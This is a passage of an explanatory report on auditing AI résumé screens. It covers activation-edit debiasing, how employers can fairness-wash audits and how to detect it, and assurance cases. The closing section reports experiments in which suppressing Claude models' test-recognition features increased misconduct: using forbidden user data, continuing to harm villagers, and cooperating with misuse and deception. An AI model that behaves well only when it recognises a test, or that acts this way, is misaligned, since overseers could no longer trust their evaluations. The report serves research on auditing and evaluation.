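1. *Prepare the résumés.* Write each one in three versions. One signals gender only by the name, one only by weak clues such as clubs and career history, and one by both.
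2. *Match the acceptance rates.* Rank the candidates by each model's log-odds of a Yes and accept the same share, say 40%, in every model.
3. *Apply the same edits to every model.* These should be a linear edit at one middle layer, a linear edit at every layer and position, a nonlinear erasure at the middle layer, and a random disturbance of the same size as the real edit. Fit each edit to résumés with names only, then repeat with all the signals.
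4. *Train new probes.* Use linear and nonlinear ones, at the edited layer and at every layer after it, on résumés that played no part in the edit.
5. *Measure the decisions and the cost.* Record the remaining matched-pair gap for each version of the résumés, and how often the model still rejects candidates who lack a required qualification.

The method for finding the direction has to stay the same when comparing models. Agarwal found that switching from one common method to another changed AUROC by 0.15, which could easily hide a difference between model sizes. Longer activations alone can also make larger models seem to contain more information, because a linear probe with 5,000 inputs can fit 2,000 training résumés perfectly even if the labels are random. Compressing every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before training the probes would reduce this problem, provided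 the compression doesn't discard the attribute.

| Hypothesis | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More nonlinear | After the linear edit, nonlinear probes gain a growing lead over linear ones as models get larger, and only the nonlinear erasure closes the gap in decisions | The lead stays the same or shrinks, and the linear edit works equally well at every size |
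| More redundant | The edit fitted to names misses more of the gap from other clues in larger models, and fitting it to all the signals fixes this | The edit fitted to names removes the same share of the gap from every signal at every size |
| Inferred again | After the single-layer edit, probes recover gender in later layers more accurately in larger models, and the gap is widest on résumés with many clues | Probes in later layers stay at chance, or the recovery is no better in larger models |

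If decisions differ in 10% of pairs, about 3,800 matched pairs per model would give a margin of error of 1 point on each gap. The margin on the difference between two models would be about 1.4 points, small enough to detect an increase in the remaining gap from 1 point to 3.

The main difficulty is that models of some sizes may have no bias to begin with, so an edit would have no gap to close. Researchers could fine-tune every model to have the same initial gap, but a preference added this way might be easier to remove than one learned from the original training data. It would be better to search for prompts that produce a similar gap in each model without fine-tuning, and to report the share of that gap that each edit removes.

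## Detecting and preventing fairness-washing

Every test described so far relies on the employer to report its results honestly and completely. An employer facing a lawsuit has reasons not to, and one that believes in its own product can mislead an auditor without realizing it. Fairness-washing (or fairwashing) means making an unfair system appear fair to an auditor or the public.

### A fair-looking stand-in for an unfair model

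In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave the first formal statement of the problem, which concerned explanations. They imagine a company whose model is too complex for an auditor to follow. When the auditor asks for an explanation, the company supplies a short list of if-then rules that usually gives the same decisions as the model. The rules' fidelity is the share of people for whom they give the same decision as the model. If fidelity is high and the rules treat groups much more equally than the model does, the explanation is plausible but misleading.

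Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

where unfairness is the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. A higher β makes the rules look fairer but agree with the model less often. In one test, the model predicted from census data whether people had high incomes, with a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best rule list had a gap of 5.8 points and agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. A tool that ranks inputs by importance placed gender second for the model and last for the rules.

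High fidelity is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a model selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Each of these stand-ins agrees with it on 90% of people:

| | Honest stand-in | Fairness-washed stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 42 | 30 |
| Women selected | 26 | 30 |
| Gap | 16 points | 0 |
| Selected men whom the stand-in also selects | 36 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Selected women whom the stand-in also selects | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
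| Rejected men whom the stand-in selects | 6 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Rejected women whom the stand-in selects | 8 of 80 | 10 of 80 |

Even the honest stand-in understates the gap. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) prove that this is unavoidable. If a stand-in makes errors at the same rates in both groups, its gap is the model's gap multiplied by T − F, where T is the share of the model's selections that the stand-in repeats and F is the share of the model's rejections that it reverses. In this example, the stand-in's gap is 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16. An imperfect explanation of an unfair model therefore makes the model look fairer, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the company cheated.

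The errors are more revealing. The honest stand-in gets 10% of the people wrong in every row, while the other one makes its errors in whichever direction closes the gap. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues built FRAUD-Detect, a detector that measures how much the error rates differ between groups. It needs only the two sets of decisions, not access to the model. When they simulated a company that knew about the detector and tried to evade it, the stand-in could not get its gap below 10 points.

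Testing an explanation's rules on new people is a less dependable way to detect fairness-washing. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) reports that fairness-washed explanations can carry over to people outside the group they were built for, and even to other models. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no explanation fitted to a model's outputs afterwards can certify that the model's reasoning is fair.

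### Manipulating the audit itself

A company can also mislead an auditor without offering an explanation, by manipulating the records it hands over, the answers it gives, or the model it runs after the audit.

#### Choosing the records

In 2020, Fukuchi and colleagues introduced *stealthily biased sampling*, in which a company selects records that look fair but still resemble its full data. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, treat this as the problem of finding the smallest change to the data that raises the impact ratio to the required level. They assume a supervisory authority can later obtain the full data and test whether the sample could plausibly be a random draw from it.

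Suppose an employer's system selected 40% of 5,000 men and 28% of 5,000 women, a ratio of 0.70. A random sample of 500 men and 500 women would contain about 200 selected men and 140 selected women. The employer could raise the ratio to 0.80 by submitting a sample with 190 selected men and 152 selected women. Counts in random samples often vary by 10 or 12 people in each group, so a test at the usual 5% level would not detect the manipulation. In a sample five times as large, the employer would have to shift the counts by 50 men and 60 women to reach the same ratio, and the test would detect the change.

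An authority with the full data can check whether the system is fair by calculating the ratio directly. It needs the test to find out whether the employer misled the auditor. An auditor who draws the sample avoids most of this problem, provided the list of records is complete.

#### Changing the answers

An employer that recognises the auditor's questions can give them special answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) ask whether auditors can detect this using what they already know about the task. An auditor might have 200 résumés that experienced recruiters have labelled as suitable or unsuitable, and become suspicious if the system gets too many of them wrong.

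They prove that this fails if the employer knows what the auditor will accept, because it can then choose answers that are both fair and believable. The proof assumes that such answers exist and that the auditor would never reject an honest system. Keeping the labels private helps, but not always. Suppose the honest system gets 15% of the labels wrong, the auditor tolerates 20%, and the employer changes 10% of its answers to close the gap. If all the changes are mistakes, the error rate rises to 25% and the auditor notices. If half of them correct earlier mistakes, the rate stays at 15%.

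#### Replacing the model afterwards

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a company can add after an honest audit. They assume the company can change any decision the auditor didn't check. To widen the gap in acceptance rates in favour of men, it would accept men it had rejected and reject women it had accepted. If there are N decisions it could reverse this way and the auditor checks B of them, the gap can grow by at least (N − B)/s, where s is the size of the larger group.

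Suppose the audited model selects 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. Then N = 600 + 400 = 1,000. Even if an auditor chooses the best 200 people to check, the gap can still grow by (1,000 − 200)/1,000, or 80 percentage points. To remove all room for manipulation, the auditor would have to check 1,000 people, half of all applicants.

This is a worst case. In experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, which cannot change each decision separately, the increase was well below the bound. The calculation also covers only a single audit with no later checks. A random sample of a few dozen later decisions would reveal a gap of 80 points. Verma and colleagues suggest studying repeated audits and monitoring next.

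### Four routes with an internal edit

*Fair Enough? (2023)* points out that the idea of fairness-washing extends naturally from explanations to techniques for making AI fair. But unlike a stand-in, an internal edit changes the model itself. An employer can mislead people with an edit, intentionally or not, only by testing one thing and claiming or running another. This can happen in at least four ways.

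One form of fairness-washing is to report a score that the edit is bound to lower. Suppose engineers train a probe on the original activations, and it predicts gender with 97% accuracy. After the edit, the same probe's accuracy falls to 50%. But the probe relied mostly on the direction that the edit set to a fixed value, so it would have failed even if the rest of the activation still revealed gender. Training a new linear probe on the data used to fit the edit has a similar flaw, so the auditor should ask for probes trained and tested on other résumés.

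An employer can make debiasing look more effective than it was by choosing the layer, probe or dataset after seeing the results. Suppose an edit leaves a true gap of 4 points, and each test has a standard error of 2 points. A single test has about a 6% chance of showing a gap of less than 1 point. An employer that runs 20 independent tests has a 71% chance of getting at least one such result, and it can file that one with every number accurate. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI (2023)* describes a similar temptation with explanations. A bank that rejected someone because of her demographic group could tell her instead that she would have received the loan with twice the income.

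An employer could have a model audited with an activation edit on and then deploy it with the edit off. It might do this because the edit slows the system or makes it reject candidates whom managers like. The edit often runs as a separate step after each layer, so the employer can switch it off with one setting, and the saved weights are the same either way. In Mistral Small 24B, switching it off would bring back an average race gap of 11.6 points.

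*Editing only the audited attribute.* New York's bias audit covers sex and race or ethnicity, so an employer could edit only those and never test age or disability. Testing each attribute separately can also miss bias against combinations of attributes, which Popoola and Sheppard discuss as "gerrymandering". For example, with four groups of equal size, a system could select 40% of older men and younger women but 20% of younger men and older women. It would then select 30% of each sex and each age group, so separate tests for sex and age would find no disparity.

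### Telling deceit from honest error

Each of these filings could also come from an employer that was trying to be accurate:

| What the employer files | How it could happen honestly | Records that would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| A probe score that the edit guarantees | Engineers reused a standard evaluation script | Whether anyone trained a new probe, and what happened to the result |
| The best of many test results | Engineers had to choose a layer and reported the score they used to choose it | A log of all runs, including the unreported ones |
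| Tests of an edited model, while the unedited one is in use | A software update removed the edit | Who changed the setting, when, and whether anyone ignored a warning |
| Tests of the audited attributes only | The employer followed the list in the law | Whether earlier tests had shown a problem with another attribute |

Auditors also cannot infer intent from the methods used. Lafargue and colleagues note that several ways of faking fairness are closely related to ordinary ways of reducing bias.

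Evidence that a system behaved differently during an audit is also ambiguous. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two cases involving Meta. Researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had shared with them, and critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before a study than during it. A deliberate change could explain either finding, but so could a mistake or an unrelated product update.

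The fairness claim is unsupported whether the employer lied or made a mistake. Intent affects the penalties and how much to trust the rest of the filing. An assessor who finds one of these problems should therefore reject the affected result first, then ask for the records, and accuse the employer of deceit only if the records support it.

### How much a finding can depend on the analyst

An honest analyst's choices can change a finding as much as deliberate selection can. Mahale measured this in the 2026 study of Annex IV statements with a *multiverse analysis*, which runs every combination of choices a competent analyst could defend.

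The study examined circuits, the sets of internal components and connections that supposedly produce a behaviour. The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to search for a circuit, how to switch components off and how to score the result, and took every option from published software. One search method would not run, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

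A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications. The most common statement, from 41.1% of specifications, attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. An employer could file either of these statements and cite a defensible analysis to support it.

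To see how these figures are calculated, suppose ten analysts study one model, and four reach conclusion A, three reach B and three reach C. Of the 45 possible pairs of analysts, 6 agree on A, 3 on B and 3 on C. The other 33 pairs, or 73%, disagree. The *modal share*, the share of analysts who reached the most common conclusion, is 40%.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether such a statement is fit to file. The analyst lists the defensible specifications in advance and chooses a tolerance α. The statement can be filed if the modal share is at least 1 − α. The modal share of 41.1% is too low for a tolerance of 5%, 10% or 20%. Requiring everyone to use the same scoring method, the most influential choice, would still leave 59.4% of pairs in disagreement.

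The study has one author and covers one small, old model and one task. More than half the specifications produced no circuit, and those that did relied disproportionately on one scoring method. The calculation also weights every specification equally, although real analysts probably cluster around a few popular settings. However, circuits of the same size disagreed less often than random ones, so they contained some information.

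The rule also favors vague statements. Among circuits with at least 5,000 connections, every specification led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size. An assessor should ask whether a random baseline would also pass.

#### A multiverse test for a debiasing edit

Mahale tested circuit discovery, not debiasing, so the 73.2% doesn't measure how often claims about an edit would change. The same design would work for debiasing, though. Once the employer has fixed its edit, the layers and neutral value are part of the product, so the analyst should vary only how the edit is tested. Four ways of signalling race, six prompts, five types of job and two selection rates would give 240 specifications. A program would assign each result one of three conclusions: the gap is within the limit, the gap is above it, or the test is too small to tell.

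If 204 of the 240 results are within the limit, the modal share is 85%. The other 36 results, or 15%, are outside it, so the claim passes with a tolerance of 20% and fails with one of 10%. Those 36 results matter as much as the share. If they all come from résumés that signal race through the applicant's college, the employer should limit its claim to the other signals.

The main drawback is computing time. If each specification needs about 960 matched pairs, the test requires roughly 460,000 decisions. An employer that runs an open-weight model could manage this, but an outside auditor who pays for each query might not. Testing a smaller random sample of specifications would require fewer decisions but estimate the same share less precisely.

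### Safeguards

#### Pre-registered analysis

An employer can file its plan with the auditor before the final test to prove that it chose its edit, prompts and largest acceptable gap in advance. The plan should also name the probes, the test data and the attributes. Mahale set a useful example by time-stamping the plan before the main experiment and recording the date of each later deviation and whether it was decided before or after seeing the affected result. Mahale also drafted the abstract in advance for both possible outcomes, which made it harder to present either one as a surprise.

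Registering the test plan before the test costs little money, but it takes time and makes a bad plan harder to correct. It also can't stop an employer from running the whole test privately, then registering the plan that worked. The auditor can prevent that by choosing some of the test data after the employer registers the plan.

#### Test data held by the auditor

If the auditor supplies the résumés, the employer cannot tune its edit to them. Collecting realistic résumés is expensive, though, and labeling which applicants are qualified adds to the cost. Data protection law may also restrict the use of real résumés.

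The auditor also needs new résumés after each audit run on the employer's computers, because the employer can keep copies. Names from well-known studies are a poor choice because a system could recognise them. Running a copy of the model on the auditor's own computers keeps the résumés private for longer, but the auditor must then verify that the copy matches the system in use.

#### White-box access

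White-box access lets an auditor train new probes, compare the group means and confirm which layers the edit changes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need this access for AI audits in general, because it lets them search for failures more effectively and study how a model reaches its answers. The paper also proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks.

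Others argue that regulators should not build a system around access they will seldom get. Lafargue and colleagues cite work that treats querying a model as the minimum for meaningful oversight, and other work that calls white-box access unrealistic in many cases. FRAUD-Detect is designed to need only a model's decisions because companies often refuse to hand over the model itself.

White-box access seems a reasonable demand for an edited open-weight model, because the weights are already public and the edit is a comparatively small set of vectors. Such access is much harder to obtain for a vendor's closed model. In both cases the auditor needs specialist staff, whose findings can depend on the methods they choose.

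#### Proof that the audited and deployed systems match

The simplest check is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. The auditor records it during the audit and compares it with a new one later. A fingerprint of the weights alone cannot show whether the debiasing edit is on. The fingerprint must also cover the edit, the code that applies it and the prompt. The auditor still needs evidence that the employer is running those files.

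An auditor can check with little effort whether an employer is still using the approved system by replaying past decisions. The auditor keeps a sealed copy of the system, picks random decisions from the employer's records and runs the same résumés through the copy. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9% after the debiasing edit, so the edit must have changed at least 6.8% of its decisions. If the employer had switched the edit off, replaying 100 decisions would have a 99.9% chance of revealing at least one mismatch. Rounding differences between computers can also flip a close decision, so the auditor should compare the scores too. Replaying requires the employer to keep applicants' data, and it fails if the employer falsifies its records. The auditor can make falsification riskier by comparing a few records with what applicants were told.

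*Zero-knowledge proofs* offer a stronger guarantee. They let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for using them in AI audits. An employer could commit to the fingerprint of the approved system, then prove that this system gave a particular answer to a particular résumé, while keeping the weights secret.

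Producing such a proof means rewriting the model's whole computation as additions and multiplications in a special number system, which is slow for large models. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs make sense when an auditor requests them for specific decisions. Faster options include secure hardware, which the auditor has to trust, and proofs for a random sample of decisions. Suppose an employer switches the edit off for 10% of decisions and has to prove a random 1%. Over 5,000 decisions, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one unedited decision. The employer must commit to each answer before it learns which ones it has to prove.

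A valid proof shows that the approved system produced the answer, but not that the system is fair or that the recruiter followed the answer.

#### Replication by a second analyst

A second analyst who receives the model and the claim, but not the first analyst's code, can find errors and selective reporting. As an example of why this is useful, Lan and colleagues cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

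Disagreement between analysts is weak evidence of deceit. If both used the same software with the same default settings, their agreement is also weak evidence that the result is accurate. Replication roughly doubles the cost of the analysis and requires a second team with white-box access, so it will usually be better value to replicate only the one or two results on which the filing depends.

#### Outcome monitoring

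Monitoring tracks decisions in use, so it can reveal that the employer has switched off a debiasing edit, or that there is a gap between groups on an attribute that no edit addressed. But comparing the selection rates of real applicants requires thousands of applications and data on each applicant's group membership. By the time a gap becomes clear, the system has turned people away. A change in who applies can also alter the rates even if the system works as before.

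An auditor can get a faster answer by submitting matched pairs of fictional applications. If switching off the edit produces a gap of 12 percentage points and changes the decision in 15% of pairs, about 150 pairs give a margin of error of 6 points, enough to distinguish the gap from zero. But fictional applications waste recruiters' time and may raise legal questions.

A second source of data makes it harder for a platform to hide false reports. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing (2023)* simulates a platform that alters a growing share of the answers it gives an auditor. Once it alters 32%, it appears to reach the 80% fairness threshold, and an auditor who sees only those answers passes it. But each altered answer may contradict the second source, even if that source is imperfect. In hiring, the second source could be a survey asking applicants whether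 they got an interview. Some will misremember or not reply, so the auditor has to decide in advance how many mismatches are normal.

### Trade secrets and the advantage of large firms

These safeguards may favour large firms. Suppose a full programme of internal tests costs $150,000. That is $1.50 per applicant for an employer with 100,000 applicants a year, but $150 for one with 1,000. The large employer can also hire specialists to produce an impressive file of probes and steering tests. If regulators come to expect such files, a small employer with a simple, fairer system could look worse because it has less to show. Firms with the most expertise in model internals are also best placed to manipulate internal evidence.

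To reduce costs, a vendor could pay for one internal audit and give the results to all its customers, although each customer would still have to test the model with its own prompts and applicants. Regulators could also require internal evidence only from employers that make claims about the model's internals. An employer that says its decisions do not depend on race could support this with output tests alone, while one that says it has removed race from the model would need to let someone inspect the model.

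The concern about trade secrets is more convincing for a vendor that has spent heavily on a closed model than for an employer that has added two directions to a public one, because the employer has much less to protect. The vendor has a real interest in keeping its weights private, and a leak could also help people misuse the model. Zero-knowledge proofs and inspection at the vendor's offices reduce that risk, though both take extra effort. Either company can keep its edit secret and still rely on tests of its decisions, but it shouldn't then ask an auditor to credit internal evidence that nobody outside the company has checked.

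## How much weight to give the evidence in a fairness or safety case

An assessor of a résumé screen may have a matched-pair gap, several probe scores, a steering test and a fingerprint of the deployed system. Someone still has to work out what this evidence shows as a whole. An assurance case sets out that reasoning in writing so that other people can check it.

### How evidence supports a claim

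Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, took the method from safety engineering and extended it to goals such as fairness and explainability. They describe a six-step procedure that dates from the 1990s. For a résumé screen, the steps would be roughly these:

1. State the claim.
2. Define its terms, such as which applicants it covers and which measure of fairness it uses.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it, such as testing decisions directly.
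4. Explain what the strategy relies on.
5. Develop the argument, usually by breaking the claim into subclaims.
6. Attach the evidence.

The evidence comes last, after the claim. An employer that has just edited a model is tempted to start with the edit and look for a claim it might support, which is one way "we have removed race" ends up in a filing.

Evidence also needs a warrant, the reason it supports the claim. Suppose swapping names on 960 résumés changes the interview rate by 0.6 percentage points, and the employer claims race has little effect on who gets an interview. The warrant is that these résumés resemble the ones the system will receive, and that names signal race about as strongly as anything else on a real résumé.

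A defeater can apply to the claim, the evidence or the warrant. A new test that shows a gap of 6 points is a reason to doubt the claim. If the engineers tuned the edit on those 960 résumés, the evidence is weaker than it looks. And if real applicants also reveal their race through colleges and clubs, the warrant may be false even though the count was correct.

In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) apply the method to a clinical system that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. They think most work on AI fairness relies too heavily on statistics, which developers can game. For example, a company could select equal numbers of women and men without fixing its biased model. They also object to checking fairness only just before release, when it is too late to reconsider the design.

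An example from Kaas and colleagues shows why the argument should justify its choice of fairness measure. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. Both statements can be true. Kaas and colleagues note that the company behind COMPAS never published its reasons for preferring the second measure, so outsiders couldn't challenge those reasons.

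#### Putting a number on confidence

Assurance 2.0, a more recent version of the method, requires the writer to look for defeaters and record how each was resolved. It also lets the writer assign a probability that the argument is right. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply Assurance 2.0 to the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They compare confidence in such a claim to confidence in a weather forecaster who predicts "sunny all day", which is how often forecasts like that turn out to be right.

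When every part of a case must be true, high overall confidence requires very high confidence in each part. In one example, a small fragment of a case has seven components that must all be true. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires 99.3% confidence in each one, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Adding up the doubts about each component doesn't require independence and gives almost the same answer, since 7 × 0.7% is about 5%.

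Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify a figure of 99.3% for judgements about the future. They tried using a panel of language models in place of human experts to make the estimates reproducible, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. They found the estimates useful mainly because producing them can improve the case.

### Whether assurance cases create false confidence

Critics say that the method encourages people to look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached, and that a long document with a neat diagram will persuade a busy reader that somebody has checked everything.

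In the best-known example of a flawed safety case, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, but it missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

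Defenders of the method can point out that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but in a shorter form that the people responsible for the aircraft could understand and use. Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers to review each case explicitly to find flaws. It is also fair to ask what would replace the method, since a regulator that receives the same test results without an argument has to guess the assumptions behind them and may never notice a false one.

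The reply is only partly convincing, because writing down a warrant makes it easier to attack only for someone with the time, skill and access to do so. An assessor can at least ask the employer to list the defeaters it could not answer, and if the file lists none, probably nobody looked very hard.

### A case for the résumé screen

Suppose the employer makes this top claim:

*From January to June 2027, when version 3 of the screening system chooses applicants for first interviews for information-technology jobs in New York, signals of race and gender on a résumé change the interview rate by at most 2.5 percentage points between any two of these groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men.*

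The claim is much weaker than "race has no influence on the decision", but the employer has a better chance of proving it. It covers only treatment, so the employer would need to make a separate case about the impact ratio among real applicants. It also leaves out Asian and Latino applicants, so an assessor should ask for either a wider claim or a different way of screening those applicants.

The file contains these invented results. On 960 new résumés, the largest gap between any two groups is 0.6 points. Decisions differ in 5% of the matched pairs for those two groups, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.8 to 2.0 points. The intervals for the other comparisons also lie within the limit. The largest gap is 9 points without the edit and 8 points with a random disturbance of the same size in its place. New probes still predict race with 58% balanced accuracy, but swapping the component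 they rely on between matched résumés almost never changes a decision.

Four subclaims connect these results to the top claim:

| Subclaim | Evidence in the file | Possible defeaters | Evidence that would answer them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcomes.* No gap exceeds 2.5 points on new résumés. | The matched-pair test | The engineers had seen similar résumés. The gap is small because the model accepts nearly everyone. | Results on the auditor's own résumés. Acceptance rates, and proof that the model still rejects unqualified candidates. |
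| *Internal influence.* The edit weakens the model's response to race and gender in general, not only to the names in the test. | The random-direction control, the new probes and the swaps | The engineers built the edit from names alone. Later layers infer the attribute again. Two effects cancel. | Directions recomputed from colleges, clubs and addresses. Probes and swaps at later layers. |
| *Persistence.* The result will hold until the end of June. | Tests on 20 job descriptions | Someone rewrites the prompt, compresses the model or recruits from a different pool. | A list of changes that require a retest, and the results of those retests. |
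| *Deployment.* The tested system is the one in use, and recruiters follow its answers. | A fingerprint, and a monthly replay of 100 decisions | A software update switches the edit off. Recruiters overrule the system more often for one group. | Daily checks of the edited components. A comparison of the system's answers with the interviews that took place. |

The warrant for the whole argument is that the gap will be small for the applicants named in the claim if it is small on the tested résumés, the edit also works on untested signals, nothing important changes, and the tested system decides who gets interviews.

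Internal debiasing mainly supports the second subclaim. It adds nothing to the first, because a gap of 0.6 points counts the same whether an activation edit, a new prompt or luck produced it. It adds a little to the third, since an edit that works on many signals is more likely to work on next month's résumés. It creates extra work for the fourth, because the employer now has another component that can fail.

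#### What each piece of evidence is worth

A test is informative only if it would probably have failed had the claim been false. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the screen still treats applicants differently when a résumé signals race through membership of a club, which the original tests didn't cover. Three kinds of evidence might reduce that doubt. The probabilities here are invented:

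| Evidence | Chance of passing if there is no gap | Chance of passing if there is a gap | Doubt after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe on the data used to fit a guaranteed erasure | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Swaps, and a comparison of the old direction with one computed from clubs | 90% | 45% | 11% |
| A matched-pair test with clubs | 95% | 5% | 1% |

The second row comes from Bayes' rule. The probability that a gap exists and the test passes is 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. The probability that there is no gap and the test passes is 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. After a pass, the probability of a gap is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%.

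The probe score is worthless here because the edit guarantees it. The internal tests are useful, but the matched-pair test is much better, so once someone has thought of clubs, the employer should test them with matched pairs. Internal evidence has the advantage that it may also provide some information about signals nobody has thought of.

An assessor can also use numbers like these to decide where to spend effort. Suppose the assessor's confidence is 95% for outcomes, 90% for internal influence, 80% for persistence and 95% for deployment. If the subclaims are independent, overall confidence is about 65%. A larger outcome test that raised confidence in outcomes to 99% would raise overall confidence only to 68%. Agreeing to retest after every change might raise confidence in persistence to 95%, which would raise overall confidence to 77%. Barrett and colleagues also suggest weighing how likely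 each defeater is to hold up and how much work it would take to resolve. On those grounds, the retesting agreement should come before any further study of activations.

### Three verdicts on the same file

Assessors could look at this file and disagree about the edit without disputing any of the results. One might accept the internal evidence as the main support for the claim. Another might accept it only as support for the outcome tests, and a third only as a description of what the engineers did. The verdict matters most when something changes:

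| Event | Main evidence | Support for outcome tests | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer rewrites the prompt in March | The claim stands if the internal checks still pass | The employer repeats the decision test and uses the internal checks to choose which résumés to include | The employer repeats the decision test |
| A new test finds a gap of 5 points | The employer may argue that the test was unrepresentative | The claim fails | The claim fails |
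| A new probe recovers race | The claim is in serious trouble | The employer looks for résumés on which the information matters | Nothing changes |

The argument for the first verdict is that the edit also affects inputs nobody tested. If it stops the model from using race, it justifies more confidence than testing a few hundred more résumés would. But the mathematics doesn't cover everything that later layers can use, and in FairGap the internal difference shrank while the difference in recommendations grew. The first verdict would suit a developer that publishes embeddings with a proven limit on the gap in any later decision. This employer has no such proof, and it can measure its decisions.

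The third verdict is right if the auditor had no white-box access, or if the edit guaranteed the only internal result. Its supporters can also argue that applicants experience the model's decisions rather than its activations, that few auditors can check internal evidence, and that giving credit for such evidence favours large firms. But applying this verdict to the present file would discard useful information. The random-direction control shows that the improvement depended on which direction was edited, and the 58% probe score gives the auditor a reason to look for whatever signal remains.

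The second verdict seems right here. Without the internal evidence, the claim about the tested résumés would be as strong as before, but the claim about other signals of race would rest only on the hope that they behave like the tested ones. The edit should therefore count as evidence for the claim about other signals, but the employer should not use it to excuse a small or outdated outcome test.

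### Activation edits in developers' safety assessments

The employer leaves its activation edit on while the system screens applicants. In a safety assessment, developers usually use such an edit for a different purpose. They may edit a model only during testing, to find out whether it behaves well because it has recognised the test. Researchers call that recognition *evaluation awareness*.

#### Claude Sonnet 4.5

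Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes one of these experiments in detail. Anthropic's researchers had found that certain features, which are patterns in the activations that seem to correspond to concepts, grew stronger during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* names two of them, "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers suppressed such features with activation steering and reran automated tests in which the model had opportunities to act unethically.

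In one scenario, the model was competing to build the most accurate content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". The normal model did not use it. The edited model, with its "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, used the data and wrote that it was breaking the policy. In another scenario, the model ran a mine whose waste was poisoning villages downstream. The normal model refused to continue because the situation looked like a test, while the edited model continued production and treated the poisoning as an acceptable trade-off.

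Across the experiments, edits that made the model mention testing less often were associated with more misconduct. Misconduct rates never exceeded those of two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Anthropic's caveats matter as much as the result. The features might cause the model both to mention the test and to hold back, or mentioning the test might itself make it hold back. The result also doesn't require deliberate deception, since recognising a test could remind the model of its ethical principles. To find out whether the features matter without steering, the researchers examined 1,000 responses that an earlier version of the model gave to 100 staged temptations. Even among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly, and explained a small part of why the model behaved well on one occasion and badly on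 another.

#### Later models

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the next generation's system card, quotes the finding that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some misconduct, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys the model. Effects on the other tests were limited. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports much the same pattern, with little effect on deception or power-seeking. In Claude Opus 4.7, however, suppression increased deception more sharply than in any earlier generation.

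Anthropic offered two explanations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in ordinary use than the normal tests suggest. Or checking whether it is being tested may be one of the ways it detects misuse, in which case suppressing that check disables a safeguard that would still work outside the test. thezvi remarks that it should not be very hard to find out which is right. One approach would be to collect real misuse attempts that contain nothing artificial and apply the same edit. If cooperation rises just as much, the edit is probably interfering with misuse detection. The same problem arises when a gender direction also encodes résumé length.

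Results from one model also can't replace a test of another. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes similar steering, towards and away from test awareness, in several open models. The steering significantly affected safety behaviour, and the effect differed between models.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of scenarios normally and in 3% with evaluation awareness suppressed. The true rate in ordinary use could be higher than 3%. According to thezvi, steering Opus 4.6 reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced unspoken awareness, so some of the restraint caused by that awareness may have survived the edit. The true rate could also be lower, if the edit disabled a safeguard. A safety case should therefore treat the 3% as a reason to doubt the claim that misconduct is limited to 1%, not as an estimate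 of the rate in deployment.

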